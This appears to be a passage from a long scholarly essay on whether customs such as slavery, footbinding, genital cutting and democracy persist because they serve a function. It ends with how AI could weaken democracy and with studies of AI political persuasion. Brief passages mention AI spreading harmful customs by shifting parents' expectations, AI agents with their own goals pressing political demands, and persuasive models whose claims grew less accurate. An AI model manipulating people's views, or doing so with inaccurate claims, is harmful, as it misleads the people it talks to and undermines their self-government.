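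*The Economic Geography of American Slavery* (Allen, Chen and Naidu, 2025) finds that slavery reduced output. It models the American economy of 1860, with slaveholders deciding where enslaved people live, what work they do and how hard they do it. In the model, freeing everyone leads many people to leave Southern farms for the North and for manufacturing and services, and national output rises by 9.1 per cent. Slaveholders' profits vanish, and the welfare of workers who were already free falls by 0.7 per cent because they face more competition for good jobs. These figures suggest that slavery benefited slaveholders at the expense of enslaved people and total output. The model assumes that freed people could move about as easily as anyone else, but many faced violence and laws that restricted their movement, so the actual gain in output was probably smaller or slower to arrive.

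The effect of slavery on a society's strength also changed over time. Wright (2020), in *Tawney Lecture 2019*, argues that the Atlantic economy of the 18th century depended on sugar, and sugar on slaves. But free farmers could grow cotton, the great crop of the 19th century, efficiently on farms of any size. They did so after the Civil War, and by the 1880s the price of cotton in Liverpool had returned to its earlier level. Wright concludes that slavery was still highly profitable to slaveholders but no longer essential to industrial economies. Part of Williams's argument therefore holds, because industrial growth made countries better able to bear the loss of slavery, even though it did not make slavery unprofitable.

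The Civil War could be a case of selection between societies, since the free states won with more people and factories. But they went to war to keep the South in the Union and made emancipation a war aim only later. By then slavery had existed in English-speaking North America for more than two centuries.

### Whether slavery would have ended anyway

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that abolition was contingent, meaning history could easily have gone another way. He draws on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, who studied why a British movement against the slave trade appeared in the late 1780s and not earlier. Brown's broad answer, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, is the American Revolution and its aftermath. During the conflict, Britons and colonists had accused each other of hypocrisy about liberty and slavery. Opposing the slave trade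 afterwards gave Britons a way to show their own virtue. If the colonies had stayed in the empire, their planters would also have had a say in its politics.

According to the podcast 80,000 Hours, Brown accepts none of the usual reasons for thinking that abolition was inevitable, such as rising wealth and education. HistPhil (2023), a blog on the history of philanthropy, notes that almost all current scholarship on abolitionism at least implies that mass opposition to slavery was not inevitable.

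The replies to MacAskill mostly concern what ended slavery. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* criticizes him for focusing on people who changed minds and neglecting revolution, war and the compensation paid to slaveowners. Logos' *What We Owe the Past* calls his understanding of history strangely naive. The criticism seems fair as history. Slaves in Haiti freed themselves in a revolt that began in 1791, and it took an army to free those in the American South. But the criticism does little to show that abolition was inevitable, since revolts and wars can also fail.

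A better objection is that Brown's evidence concerns timing. Suppose that after 1787 a movement strong enough to end slavery had a 10 per cent chance of forming in each decade. The chance that none would have formed in the 24 decades since is about 8 per cent. If the chance per decade was instead 2 per cent, the chance that none would have formed is about 62 per cent. We cannot work out from the history of one movement which chance per decade is closer to the truth.

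The many other countries that abolished slavery did not decide independently. Brazil stopped importing slaves in 1850 and Cuba in 1867, both under British coercion. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending about 80 per cent of the Atlantic trade. The worldwide disappearance of legal slavery is therefore much weaker evidence of a general tendency than the same number of independent decisions would be.

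### Human sacrifice and inherited rank

Counting cases is also a problem in the study of human sacrifice. In many societies, priests or chiefs ritually killed people to please a god or to mark a ruler's burial or the launch of a new canoe. According to the social control hypothesis, these killings helped keep a ruling class in power by giving its authority supernatural backing.

Watts and colleagues tested the hypothesis in *Ritual human sacrifice promoted and sustained the evolution of stratified societies* (2016), using 93 traditional cultures of the Austronesian peoples, who originated in Taiwan and settled islands from Madagascar to Easter Island. The researchers sorted the cultures by how far children inherited their parents' wealth and status, and recorded whether each had practised human sacrifice.

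| Degree of stratification | Cultures | With human sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian: no inherited differences | 20 | 5 (25%) |
| Moderate: inherited differences, but people could rise or fall | 46 | 17 (37%) |
| High: inherited differences and little mobility | 27 | 18 (67%) |

The pattern could be a result of shared ancestry. If settlers from one homeland took both sacrifice and hereditary chiefs to ten islands, those islands are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. Watts and colleagues therefore used family trees of the Austronesian languages to estimate how the cultures had descended from common ancestors. They then modelled how often cultures gained or lost each trait along the branches, and tested whether having one trait changed the chance of gaining or losing the other. They used many plausible trees because the exact one is unknown.

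The model that linked human sacrifice and social stratification fitted better. Stratified cultures that practised sacrifice were less likely to become egalitarian again than those that did not. Sacrifice also made cultures more likely to develop a rigid class system, but it did not seem to create inequality in egalitarian cultures.

These findings are inferred from observers' descriptions of cultures in the last few centuries, not from records of change as it happened. A family tree also leaves out the copying between neighbouring islands. Some other factor, such as frequent war, might have encouraged both sacrifice and strong chiefs. Scientific American warns against generalising too far from any study of this kind. A third of the most stratified cultures had no recorded sacrifice, so rulers evidently had other ways to stay in power.

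If the hypothesis is right, human sacrifice served rulers. Watts wrote on his website, as quoted by R&D World, that the victims were often people who had fallen out of favour with the elite. A feared chief might also have organised better irrigation or larger war fleets, which would have strengthened the whole society, but the study did not measure this.

Hawaii shows that a hierarchy may depend little on human sacrifice by the time the practice ends. King Kamehameha II abolished the old religion, including its sacrifices, in 1819, a few months before the first Christian missionaries landed. The monarchy lasted until 1893. Something other than sacrifice could support the hierarchy, as one would expect from Hempel's argument about functional explanation.

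### How footbinding ended within a generation

Rulers had little use for footbinding by the time most Chinese families practised it, and some tried to end it. When a girl was about six to eight years old, her mother or another woman bent the four smaller toes under the sole and wrapped the foot tightly, day and night, to produce a pointed foot about four inches long. The binding hurt for years, and perhaps one girl in ten died of it. The custom appeared under the Song dynasty (960–1279), and by 1835 between 50 and 80 per cent of Chinese women had bound feet, depending on the place. The Manchu emperors, who had conquered China, banned footbinding in 1665, but the ban failed despite severe penalties.

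Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, explains footbinding as a marriage convention. He thinks it began as a way for emperors and rich men to keep control of their many women. Families who hoped to marry their daughters into higher-ranking families copied the practice, and families below copied them. Eventually parents at almost every level believed that no respectable man would marry a woman with natural feet. Most men had only one wife and would have been better off if she were healthy, but a family that stopped binding on its own would have ruined its daughter's marriage prospects. Nobody had to fine such a family, as the villagers do in Boyd and Richerson's model of punishment, because other parents only had to choose a different bride for their sons.

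A convention of this kind can last for centuries and then collapse. Let x be the share of other families that have given up footbinding. Suppose a family that binds its daughter's feet scores 3x, because bound feet set her apart more when fewer girls have them. A family that does not bind them scores 9x − 3, because its daughter is healthier but can marry only into families that have also stopped.

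- If nobody else has stopped, binding scores 0 and stopping scores −3, so every family binds.
- If one third of families promise one another to stop, each scores 0 and is no worse off than under the old custom. The promise has to cover sons as well, so that the daughters have someone to marry.
- Other families still do better by binding until half have stopped. Beyond that point everyone wants to stop.
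- Suppose a campaign then persuades parents that natural feet are worth 1.5 more than they had thought. The tipping point falls from one half to one quarter. The third of families who have already promised are now enough to bring over all the rest.

If everyone stops, each family scores at least 6 instead of 0. No family could get there alone.

Mackie argues that Chinese reformers did almost exactly this, without the theory. From 1874 missionaries, and later much larger Chinese societies, asked parents to pledge not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. They also told people that the rest of the world managed without the custom. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Peking, the share with bound feet fell from 99 per cent in 1889 to 94 per cent in 1899 and zero in 1919. These must be figures for successive groups of girls, since binding could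 not be reversed in grown women. Mackie thinks general modernisation explains the decline poorly, because the Chinese family changed later and much more gradually. In the 1860s a missionary had thought that only poverty kept women with unbound feet from binding them.

*Bound Feet, Young Hands* (Bossen and Gates 2017) offers a rival account based on interviews with some 1,800 elderly women. Girls in much of rural China spun, wove and did other handwork from an early age, and binding kept them sitting at their work because they could hardly walk. When factories began to sell cheaper yarn and cloth, the girls' work lost its value, and parents no longer had a reason to bind their feet. Gates had found in earlier research that binding was more common where girls' work could be done sitting down. Her informants had hardly ever heard propaganda against the custom. If Bossen and Gates are right,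 footbinding served households at the expense of their daughters, and economic change ended it.

In reply to Gates's early findings, Mackie argued that the two theories fit together, because families openly weighed a better marriage against the need for heavy labour. This seems plausible, since the value of handwork could have affected how much a family gained from binding, while the marriage market made all the families in a district stop at about the same time. But the encyclopedia article *Bound feet* reports that in Hebei, the province that includes Tinghsien, John Shepherd found no connection between handicraft industries and the share of women with bound feet. The convention is the better explanation, at least for that region.

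### Genital cutting and the evidence from Sudan

Mackie wrote about footbinding in China partly to find a way to end female genital cutting in Africa. The harshest form, infibulation, involves cutting away a girl's external genitals and closing the wound, leaving a very small opening. It can cause haemorrhage, infection, infertility and obstructed births. Mothers who love their daughters have it done because they believe no one will marry an uncut woman.

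Some of Mackie's evidence fits the view that genital cutting is a convention very well. In a 1980 survey of Somali university students, 60 per cent of the women and 58 per cent of the men wanted to abolish it. Yet 66 per cent of the women and 50 per cent of the men planned to have it done to their own daughters. Among educated Sudanese, each sex blamed the other for keeping the custom going. Infibulation was also spreading in western Sudan, where poorer families adopted it to make their daughters acceptable to richer newcomers from the north. In the town of Nyertete, it became universal within twenty years of its introduction.

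Mackie predicted that pledges would work in Africa too. Villagers in Senegal, who had not heard of his theory, invented the same technique in the late 1990s, beginning in Malicounda. Mackie took their success as confirmation, and public declarations became a common campaign method.

In 2015 a team led by Charles Efferson and Sonja Vogt tested Mackie's theory in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira. If families lose by differing from their neighbours, we would expect nearly all families in a community to cut their daughters, or nearly none. To avoid relying on what parents chose to admit, the researchers checked girls starting school for henna on their feet, which families apply when a girl is cut, often in the summer before her first term. Quartz's *We don't really know what motivates families to circumcise their daughters* reports that the rates were neither very high nor very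 low, and that families who cut lived right next to families who didn't. The team's paper, *Female genital cutting without a cutting norm*, concluded that the custom there was not the kind of convention Mackie described.

This limits what a pledge can achieve. Suppose that 40 per cent of families would cut their daughters whatever others did, 40 per cent never would, and 20 per cent follow the majority. The rate will settle at either 60 or 40 per cent, and no declaration can push it below 40 per cent. The University of Zurich, where several of the researchers worked, said in its account of the study that declarations may simply bring together families who were already inclined to stop.

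A defender of Mackie could reply that neighbours may belong to different marriage markets. If each kin group in a village marries only within itself, each could have its own convention. Settling this requires data on who marries whom. But the Sudanese evidence counts heavily against a single tipping point in each village. Research in Ethiopia also suggests a less uniform process. In a study of over 5,000 adults in nine Arsi Oromo communities, the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology and its partners found that support for cutting spread through everyday contact with relatives and friends, although most of the community did not support it.

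Change may also stop halfway. *A Stepping Stone Approach to Understanding Harmful Norms* (Gulesci, Jindani and colleagues, 2021) studies Somalia, where many families have moved from infibulation to a milder form of cutting. The milder form hurts girls less and may make it easier for families to stop cutting altogether. But it could also become a new norm that families have less reason to give up because they find it easier to live with.

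### When a claim of hidden benefit can be tested

The anthropologist Robert Edgerton collected many more harmful customs in *Sick Societies* (1992). He argued that a long-lived custom need not help the people who follow it, although some of his colleagues assumed it must. In his view people often misjudge what their customs do to them, and some traditions leave a population hungry, ill or afraid without killing it off. One of his cases is the Marind-anim of New Guinea, whose fertility rites damaged women's ability to have children. They kept up their numbers by raiding other peoples for children.

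Functionalists can reply that an outsider may see the harm of a custom and miss its benefit. They are sometimes right, as with the Tukanoans' slow way of preparing manioc. So one shouldn't call a custom harmful just because nobody can say what it is for.

A functional explanation of these practices is worth taking seriously when it makes a prediction. Two researchers suggested that infibulation in Somalia protected girls who herded sheep and goats, by reducing smells that attract predators. If that were the reason, townspeople and farmers would not practise it. Mackie points out that they do, both in the cities and along the Nile, so the suggestion fails. Bossen and Gates's theory of footbinding also makes predictions, about where girls' feet would be bound and when the practice would stop, so Shepherd could test it.

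Other proposed benefits are much harder to test. Writers have credited genital cutting with strengthening group solidarity, limiting population and preserving midwives' status. Almost any painful custom that everyone shares could be said to build solidarity. The reply becomes untestable once its defenders treat a custom's survival as proof that it is useful, or look for a new beneficiary each time the last one turns out to have been worse off. They should be able to say who benefits, how, and what would get worse if people stopped.

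We can test whether a custom met an important need by looking at what happened after it ended. If footbinding met one, families in Tinghsien should have been in some trouble by the 1920s, unless the need had gone or something else was meeting it. Either of these explanations is acceptable if there is separate evidence for it. Without that evidence, Edgerton's simpler explanation, that people can be stuck with a custom that does them no good, is preferable.

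### Which of the three claims suffer

These cases barely weaken the survival limit, because most of the societies fed themselves and raised children. But a society with a harmful way of life can escape the limit for as long as it can bring in people from elsewhere. In the 27 years between the ban on the slave trade and emancipation, the slave population of Britain's new sugar colonies fell by 25 per cent, a rate that would have halved it in about 64 years. The plantations had lasted because their owners kept buying people from Africa. The Marind-anim also replaced their members from other societies, through raids, as the Shakers did through converts.

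Footbinding is the strongest evidence here against the performance filter, at least on Mackie's account. It crippled much of the female population for centuries, and competition did not remove it. The Manchus, who did not bind feet, conquered the Han Chinese, who still kept the custom for more than two hundred years. In Sudan, imitation helped spread genital cutting, because families who envied the newcomers' wealth copied the custom even though it had nothing to do with that wealth. Genital cutting in Gezira is less clear evidence against the filter, since families there may have private reasons for it that nobody has yet measured.

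If Bossen and Gates are right about footbinding, it is evidence against the moral filter instead, since households profited from hurting their daughters. Human sacrifice is weaker evidence against it, because the link with rank rests on a statistical reconstruction. Slavery is the strongest evidence, because it long brought wealth and power to the states that practised it, and Britain gave it up at an economic cost. Joshua Cohen can still say that the injustice of slavery helped to end it, because many Britons opposed it on moral grounds. But they were acting against economic pressure, and they could do so because they had a Parliament to petition and a country rich enough to afford the loss.

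The two marriage customs also show how quickly a practice can change without any functional pressure. Footbinding disappeared from Tinghsien about as quickly as infibulation became universal in Nyertete. Mackie attributes such changes to shifts in what parents expect other parents to do. An AI system that most families consulted about their children could change those expectations within months, and it could spread a harmful custom as easily as end one.

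## Whether democracy and liberal values depend on the value of human labour

Bossen and Gates argue that Chinese parents stopped binding their daughters' feet once factories had made the girls' handwork worthless. An arrangement that people are proud of could end in the same way if it lasted only because it was useful to someone. Democracy is the most studied case. Many researchers attribute its spread to what ordinary people could do for their rulers as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, or against them as strikers and rebels. If AI systems did the work, fought the wars and policed the streets, rulers might have less reason to let people vote.

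States have existed for about five thousand years, and until the last two centuries nearly all of them were dictatorships. A few small states in ancient Greece came close to democracy, but only for a couple of hundred years. People who can vote a government out are much better able to defend other liberal values, such as free speech and equality before the law, although these values do not depend entirely on elections.

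### How competition limits the forms a society can take

The political scientist Allan Dafoe has proposed a general theory of such pressures, which he calls military-economic adaptationism. People can arrange their technology and institutions in many ways, but military and economic competition pushes societies away from arrangements that leave them poorer or easier to defeat. Dafoe thinks scholars who stress human choice and scholars who stress the force of technology can both be right, mainly because they study different scales. Over ten years, voters and firms may decide whether one city builds railways or roads, but over centuries and across continents, societies that reject useful technology tend to fall behind.

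Japan is a possible example of military competition quickly favouring mass armies but much less clearly favouring democracy. Its rulers kept most foreigners out for more than two centuries and preserved the privileges of a hereditary warrior class, the samurai. American warships arrived in 1853. Twenty years later Japan had a conscript army, and in 1876 the government forbade most samurai to wear swords. But it did not give all adult men the vote until 1925.

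The pressure also varies over time. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that countries adopt new technology partly to avoid attack or coercion, and that the structure of the international system affects how strongly they compete. Dafoe's theory should therefore explain less in periods when states have little to fear from one another.

### Why elites gave people the vote

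Elections allow a poor majority to tax a rich minority, so it is puzzling that rich minorities often introduced them. Britain extended the right to vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Taxes rose from 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to 19 per cent in 1927. Income inequality in England and Wales also fell. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has all of it, went from 0.63 in 1871 to 0.44 in 1901.

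The economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson think that elites gave way because they feared revolution. The argument of Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, runs as follows:

1. A rich elite governs a poor majority that cannot vote.
2. From time to time, the poor have a good opportunity to revolt.
3. The elite can offer them money, but the opportunity will pass, and the elite will then have no reason to keep paying.
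4. The poor foresee this, so a promise of money may not stop them.
5. The vote is harder to take back. It lets the poor set taxes themselves after the danger has passed, so they accept it instead of revolting.

Suppose that 80 poor people earn 1 a year each and 20 rich people earn 11. Taxes can take at most half of everyone's income, because people would hide their earnings if the rate were higher. If the government taxes at this rate and shares the money equally, each poor person ends up with 2 and each rich person with 7. A revolt would destroy 60 per cent of the economy, leaving 1.5 a year for each poor person and nothing for the rich. If the rich accept the tax for one year and then end it, a poor person gets 2 once and 1 a year afterwards. A poor person who looks more than two years ahead would rather revolt. With the vote, the poor can have 2 every year. Each rich person then loses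 4 a year, but would lose all 11 in a revolt.

In the model, if the poor can threaten revolt often enough, they can rely on regular payments and do not need the vote. In the example, this happens when opportunities to revolt arise in more than about 44 per cent of years, if people value each year's income 10 per cent less than the previous year's. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, created a welfare state. But if revolt would destroy more than about 73 per cent of the economy, the poor would get less than 1 from it, so the elite would concede neither money nor votes.

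Some of the history fits the idea that the threat of revolution leads to democratic reform. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* notes that Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands introduced democratic reforms after the 1848 revolutions in France and parts of Germany. Acemoglu and Robinson consider three other explanations: that the elite's values changed, that rival factions within the elite wanted new supporters, and that the middle class pushed for reform. They think all three contributed, especially to women gaining the vote, but that the threat of revolution mattered most in extending the vote to poorer people in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden.

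Industrial elites had less to fear from voters than landowners did, and more to fear from denying people the vote. Land is easy to seize and divide among farmers, and it cannot be moved abroad, whereas splitting up a car factory would ruin it, and its owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Factory owners also benefited from some of the things voters wanted, such as schools. Refusing reform became more dangerous because workers lived close together in cities, where they could organise, and because a strike at one factory could stop production at many others.

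The 2000 model assumes that elites can never take the vote back, but sometimes they do. Acemoglu and Robinson's *Theory of Political Transitions* mentions many Latin American military coups that aimed specifically to reduce redistribution. Their later book, *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, argues that democracy is less stable where inequality is high and where elites hold land or other assets that are easy to tax. For countries that are already democratic, the risk is that AI would give elites stronger reasons to take power back and less to fear if they tried.

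### Soldiers, educated workers and economic growth

Democracy may have lasted for different reasons than it arose. Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviews research on both questions. The main explanations for its rise are economic development that reduced inequality, the need for large armies, and the growing value of educated workers. It could have lasted because democracies seem to grow faster, win more wars and make better decisions than dictatorships, in part by processing information better.

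Rulers who needed large armies had to persuade people to risk their lives. Giving soldiers the vote was a credible way to promise them something in return, and most European countries passed their universal suffrage laws around the time of major wars. Rulers also needed taxes to pay for the wars, and taxpayers asked for the vote in exchange. A country also gains from educated workers, but an industrialist who paid for schools might wait decades for the benefit and would have to share it with competitors. Von Knebel therefore doubts that schooling would have appealed much to individual factory owners.

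In the best-known estimate of democracy's economic effect, *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019) found that becoming a democracy raises a country's GDP per person by about 20 per cent in the long run. They took account of each country's earlier economic path because dictatorships tend to collapse during economic crises, and MIT News reports that new democracies then spend several years recovering, so a simple comparison would be misleading. If the gain arrived evenly over 25 years, it would add about 0.7 per cent a year. That is enough to matter in competition between countries, but a neighbour would find it hard to notice in any one year.

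This supports the performance filter, since it suggests that a widely shared value also makes countries richer. But the gain to the country does not explain why elites accepted democracy. In the earlier example, a rich person whose income had fallen from 11 to 7 would have only 8.4 after a 20 per cent increase. The evidence on war is also hard to interpret, since democracies may win more often because they are more careful about which wars they start.

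### The argument that automation would reverse these incentives

In 2021 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued that democracy will probably decline over the next several centuries if people are still around. He applied Acemoglu and Robinson's mechanism to a world in which machines replace human labour. If machines did the work and the fighting, people could no longer put pressure on elites by striking or refusing conscription, and elites would gain nothing from educating them. If machines could also suppress protests better than police officers can, the threat of revolt would largely disappear.

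Elites would also have more to lose from elections. Without work, people would live on investments or welfare. The many voters on welfare might demand much more redistribution, since nobody could plausibly claim to have earned a fortune through hard work. Suppose automation leaves the 80 poor people in the earlier example with no earnings and gives each of the 20 rich people 15. The same tax would now cost each rich person 6 instead of 4.

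But Acemoglu and Robinson's model does not imply that automation alone would make elites safe. People with no income would gain from any revolt that left them something to share, so they would be more willing to revolt. Garfinkel's conclusion therefore depends heavily on whether AI makes revolt hopeless. If revolt could still succeed, elites would have even more reason to make concessions.

Garfinkel also argues from history that five thousand years of dictatorship followed by two hundred years of democracy is not a strong reason to expect democracy to last, because two-century trends often reverse. European witch-hunting, for example, spread rapidly in the sixteenth century and had almost vanished by the early eighteenth. Garfinkel estimated a roughly 80% chance that a substantially smaller share of people will live in democracies in a thousand years. But Christianity and Islam have held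 on to their gains for far longer than two centuries, and a reader objected that Garfinkel gave no statistics on how often such trends reverse. The historical record is therefore a reason to doubt that democracy will last, but weaker support for a specific probability.

Von Knebel reaches a similar conclusion and lists five ways in which AI could weaken democracy:

- Governments may no longer need mass armies or a large educated workforce, so giving people the vote would bring them fewer benefits.
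- AI could help dictators process information and make decisions. The Soviet Union struggled to plan its economy from the centre, but a future dictatorship might benefit from having all its data in one place.
- AI could give an advantage to whoever has the fewest scruples about using it, for example in autonomous weapons.
- Automated forces could protect dictators from coups and make repression cheaper.
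- AI could increase inequality, which would give elites more to lose from redistribution.

Von Knebel thinks that, of democracy's strengths, its advantage in processing information is the most likely to disappear. In the review, Von Knebel collects plausible mechanisms but does not estimate how strong they are, and acknowledges that modern democracy is too recent to provide much data. Von Knebel also doubts Acemoglu and Robinson's theory that fear of revolt was the main cause of democratisation, partly because countries where many citizens own guns are not noticeably more democratic. That is weak evidence against the theory, since strikes, riots and demonstrations can threaten a government without guns.

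Recent setbacks for democracy also leave open whether it depends on the value of human labour. Von Knebel cites data showing that 42 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2023. Machines had not replaced most workers or soldiers in any of them, so something else must have caused much of the decline.

### What oil states suggest about governments that do not need workers

Some governments already need their citizens' work much less than others. The Gulf monarchies became rich by selling oil, which takes few people to extract. They give their citizens many services but little political power. Von Knebel thinks autocracies that use AI wealth in this way could be especially stable, because they would have popular support as well as control.

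*Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that the comparison with oil is misleading. The theory of the "rentier state" applies to governments that live mainly on money from abroad, which only a few citizens help to earn. Gulf states own their oil, so they can profit from it without taxing anyone. If private citizens owned the AI systems, a government would have to tax the owners, who could refuse to pay or shut down production. The tax would fall on capital instead of labour, but the government would still need its citizens' cooperation.

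Much then depends on who owns the AI. If millions of people owned shares in it, they would have something like the power workers have now, whereas if ten people owned it, the government would need the cooperation of those ten. Goldstein and Salib reply that voters could tax or even expropriate such a small group quite easily. But this assumes that elections still decide what happens. A company that ran the country's police drones might refuse to hand over its property even if it lost a vote.

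Norway is Goldstein and Salib's main example of a country with great oil wealth and a responsive government. It was already a stable democracy when it discovered its large oil fields in 1969, so it is evidence that resource wealth need not destroy an established democracy. It is weaker evidence about full automation, because most Norwegians still work and pay taxes, and the government relies on private companies to help extract the oil. No country has yet managed without human labour, so the Gulf states, which depend on millions of foreign workers, are also an imperfect test.

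### Farm machinery and the end of conscription

Machines have replaced a large group of workers before, and democracy seems to have benefited. Samuels and Thomson's *Lord, Peasant … and Tractor?* compared countries and found that democracy was more likely to emerge and survive where farming was more mechanised. Landowners who needed many cheap workers had a strong reason to keep them from voting, moving away or demanding higher wages. Tractors reduced the number of people landowners needed to control. *Landowners and Democracy* also reports particularly strong evidence that landowners who relied on a large supply of labour held democracy back, at least before the wave of democratisation that began in the 1970s.

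Valuable labour gives workers bargaining power if they are free to withhold it, but it also gives employers a reason to coerce them. American slaveholders kept people enslaved because their labour was extremely valuable. By making human work less valuable, AI could remove a motive for forced labour along with people's ability to strike.

But farm workers whom tractors replaced could often find jobs in cities, where factory owners needed them and they could organise more easily. If AI did nearly all work, people who lost their jobs would have nowhere similar to go. *The Coevolution of Economic and Political Development from Monarchy to Democracy* (Huang, 2007) models history as a sequence in which land, then physical capital and then human skill becomes the main factor of production. Landlords, capitalists and workers gain political power in the same order. If machines became the main factor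 again, then by the same reasoning their owners would gain political power.

Democracies have also survived without mass armies, which may have helped people to win the vote in the first place. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took the vote away from people it no longer needed as soldiers. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and has remained a democracy.

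This is good evidence against the idea that each function is necessary. But these governments still needed workers and taxpayers, who could strike, protest or refuse to pay. In Hempel's terms, something else may have met the need that conscripts once met. Automation could weaken several of these supports at once, unlike the end of conscription.

It is also uncertain how far the value of human labour will fall. Goldstein and Salib point out that people may prefer human nurses, teachers or performers, and may spend more on such services as they become richer. Even if AI were better at every task, people could still earn good wages as long as AI had more valuable work to do elsewhere. But wages could collapse if AI ran out of such work or competed with people for energy and other scarce resources.

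### When people value democracy for its own sake

Perhaps democracy lasts because people believe in it. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changes in values helped women win the vote, which is hard to explain by fear of revolution alone. Welzel links wealth to a greater emphasis on personal freedom, whether or not a government needs its citizens' labour. If these values are strong, politicians who could gain from ending elections may not want to, and officers may refuse to help those who try.

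Cultural support could preserve democracy long after it stopped serving an economic function. In the earlier example, the 20 rich people would keep elections if each valued living in a democracy at more than the 6 a year it cost. If AI made everyone much richer, giving up the same share of income might also feel like a smaller sacrifice.

But a cultural explanation of democracy makes value drift more worrying. Suppose people in power support elections partly because they need voters and partly because they believe in equality. If AI removes the need for voters, their support depends on their belief in equality, which AI could also change. Officers' consciences would also matter less if the government could replace officers with machines. Cultural explanations give reason to doubt that democracy will soon disappear, but they include no functional pressure that would restore democratic values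 if people lost them.

### How AI could strengthen democratic government

Goldstein and Salib think that many of the advantages of democracy will last or even grow. One of their arguments comes from selectorate theory, which explains policy by how many supporters a leader needs to stay in power. Suppose a leader has 100 to spend in a country of 100 people. The leader could give 20 each to five essential supporters, but just under 2 each to 51. If the same money could provide clean water worth 5 to each person, a leader who needs five supporters does better by paying them, while one who needs 51 does better by providing the water, whether or not people have jobs.

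Democracy also helps a society correct its mistakes. Voters don't need to know which policy is best, as long as they can tell when things are going badly and vote the government out. Goldstein and Salib expect this ability to become more important as AI makes the future harder to predict and longer lives allow dictators to rule for longer. They agree with von Knebel that AI may reduce democracy's advantage in gathering information. But a dictator with perfect information may still refuse to correct a policy that harms everyone else.

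AI might also give ordinary people new power over their governments. Cheap autonomous weapons could make rebellion more dangerous to rulers, though terrorists could get them just as easily. Goldstein and Salib suggest that AI agents with goals of their own might demand redistribution too. They recognise that anyone who could afford enough computing power might produce millions of AI voters, and they propose solutions such as limiting the total share of votes that AIs can have.

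These are reasons for citizens to want democracy, and some may also help a country do well. But it doesn't follow that they would keep democracy in place, as Elster's objection to functional explanations implies. Selectorate theory explains why a leader who needs 51 supporters provides clean water, but not why the leader continues to need 51. If automated police let the leader rule with only five, the benefits of clean water to everyone else would not bring elections back. Elections would return only if citizens had some way to punish the leader, or if other countries outcompeted the dictatorship.

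### When technology changes which values are useful

Democracy may be the best example of competition favouring a value that most people now endorse. But competition protects such a value only while the conditions that made it useful last. Morris thinks that farming favoured hierarchy and that fossil fuels favoured equality, and Buchanan and Powell tie inclusive moral attitudes to favourable conditions. AI could change the conditions again, and the competition that had supported democracy for two centuries might then work against it just as strongly.

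The effect would depend on whether AI reversed the pressure towards democracy or only removed it. If dictatorships with AI grew faster and fought better than democracies, competition would push countries towards dictatorship. If both did equally well, competition would favour neither. Garfinkel thinks technological and economic change explains more of the long-run change in societies than random variation in culture does. By a rough estimate, without technological and economic change, the average society of the year 1000 would have differed from that of 10,000 BC less than half as much as it did. But Garfinkel adds that random drift could matter more if selection became much weaker.

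Suppose that chance events move support for elections in a country up or down by about 2 percentage points a year. If functional pressure closes a tenth of the gap between support and some useful level each year, support will typically be about 5 points away from that level. Without any pressure, support will typically have moved about 20 points after a century, and it could move further after that. This drift could happen without anyone campaigning against elections or any dictatorship outperforming a democracy.

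Democracies could try to protect themselves before conditions change, for instance by spreading ownership of AI or writing limits on automated policing into their constitutions. The nineteenth-century elites in Acemoglu and Robinson's model did something similar when they gave up power they could not easily take back, but they acted under threat. People who now control AI might have to accept such limits before anyone could force them to, and a constitutional limit would work only if those who commanded the machines obeyed it.

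## Studies of how AI is changing values now, and what filters those changes

Constitutional limits on automated policing will not last unless people still want elections. AI could strengthen or weaken that desire by changing what people think, and since 2025 researchers have measured how well it can change people's minds. Most of the experiments are about opinions on policies and candidates, and a few are about moral judgements or conduct. Opinions, moral judgements, conduct and values are different things. For example, someone can change their mind about a tax without caring about anything new, or cheat more while still disapproving of cheating. Hardly any of the experiments provide much evidence about lasting values, because the longest follow-up of people who had talked with a persuasive AI came about ten months later.

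### How far one conversation moves an opinion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues, in conversations that averaged nine minutes. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. Models did best when the researchers told them to supply facts and evidence. The training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Giving models information about the user added less than half a point on average. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones.

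In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI could persuade people about candidates in the American, Canadian and Polish elections of 2024 and 2025. Talking to a model that argued for one candidate changed people's preferences more than television-style video adverts usually do. The participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that it is unclear whether the effects would appear in a real campaign.

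These changes fade. In the British experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested persistence over a longer period in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Their AI systems beat every kind of human persuader in the study, including 56 elite debaters, whom they beat by 4.6 points. The advantage seems to come from volume, since it vanished when the AI had to write as slowly and briefly as the debaters did. When the researchers contacted people again, a median of ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

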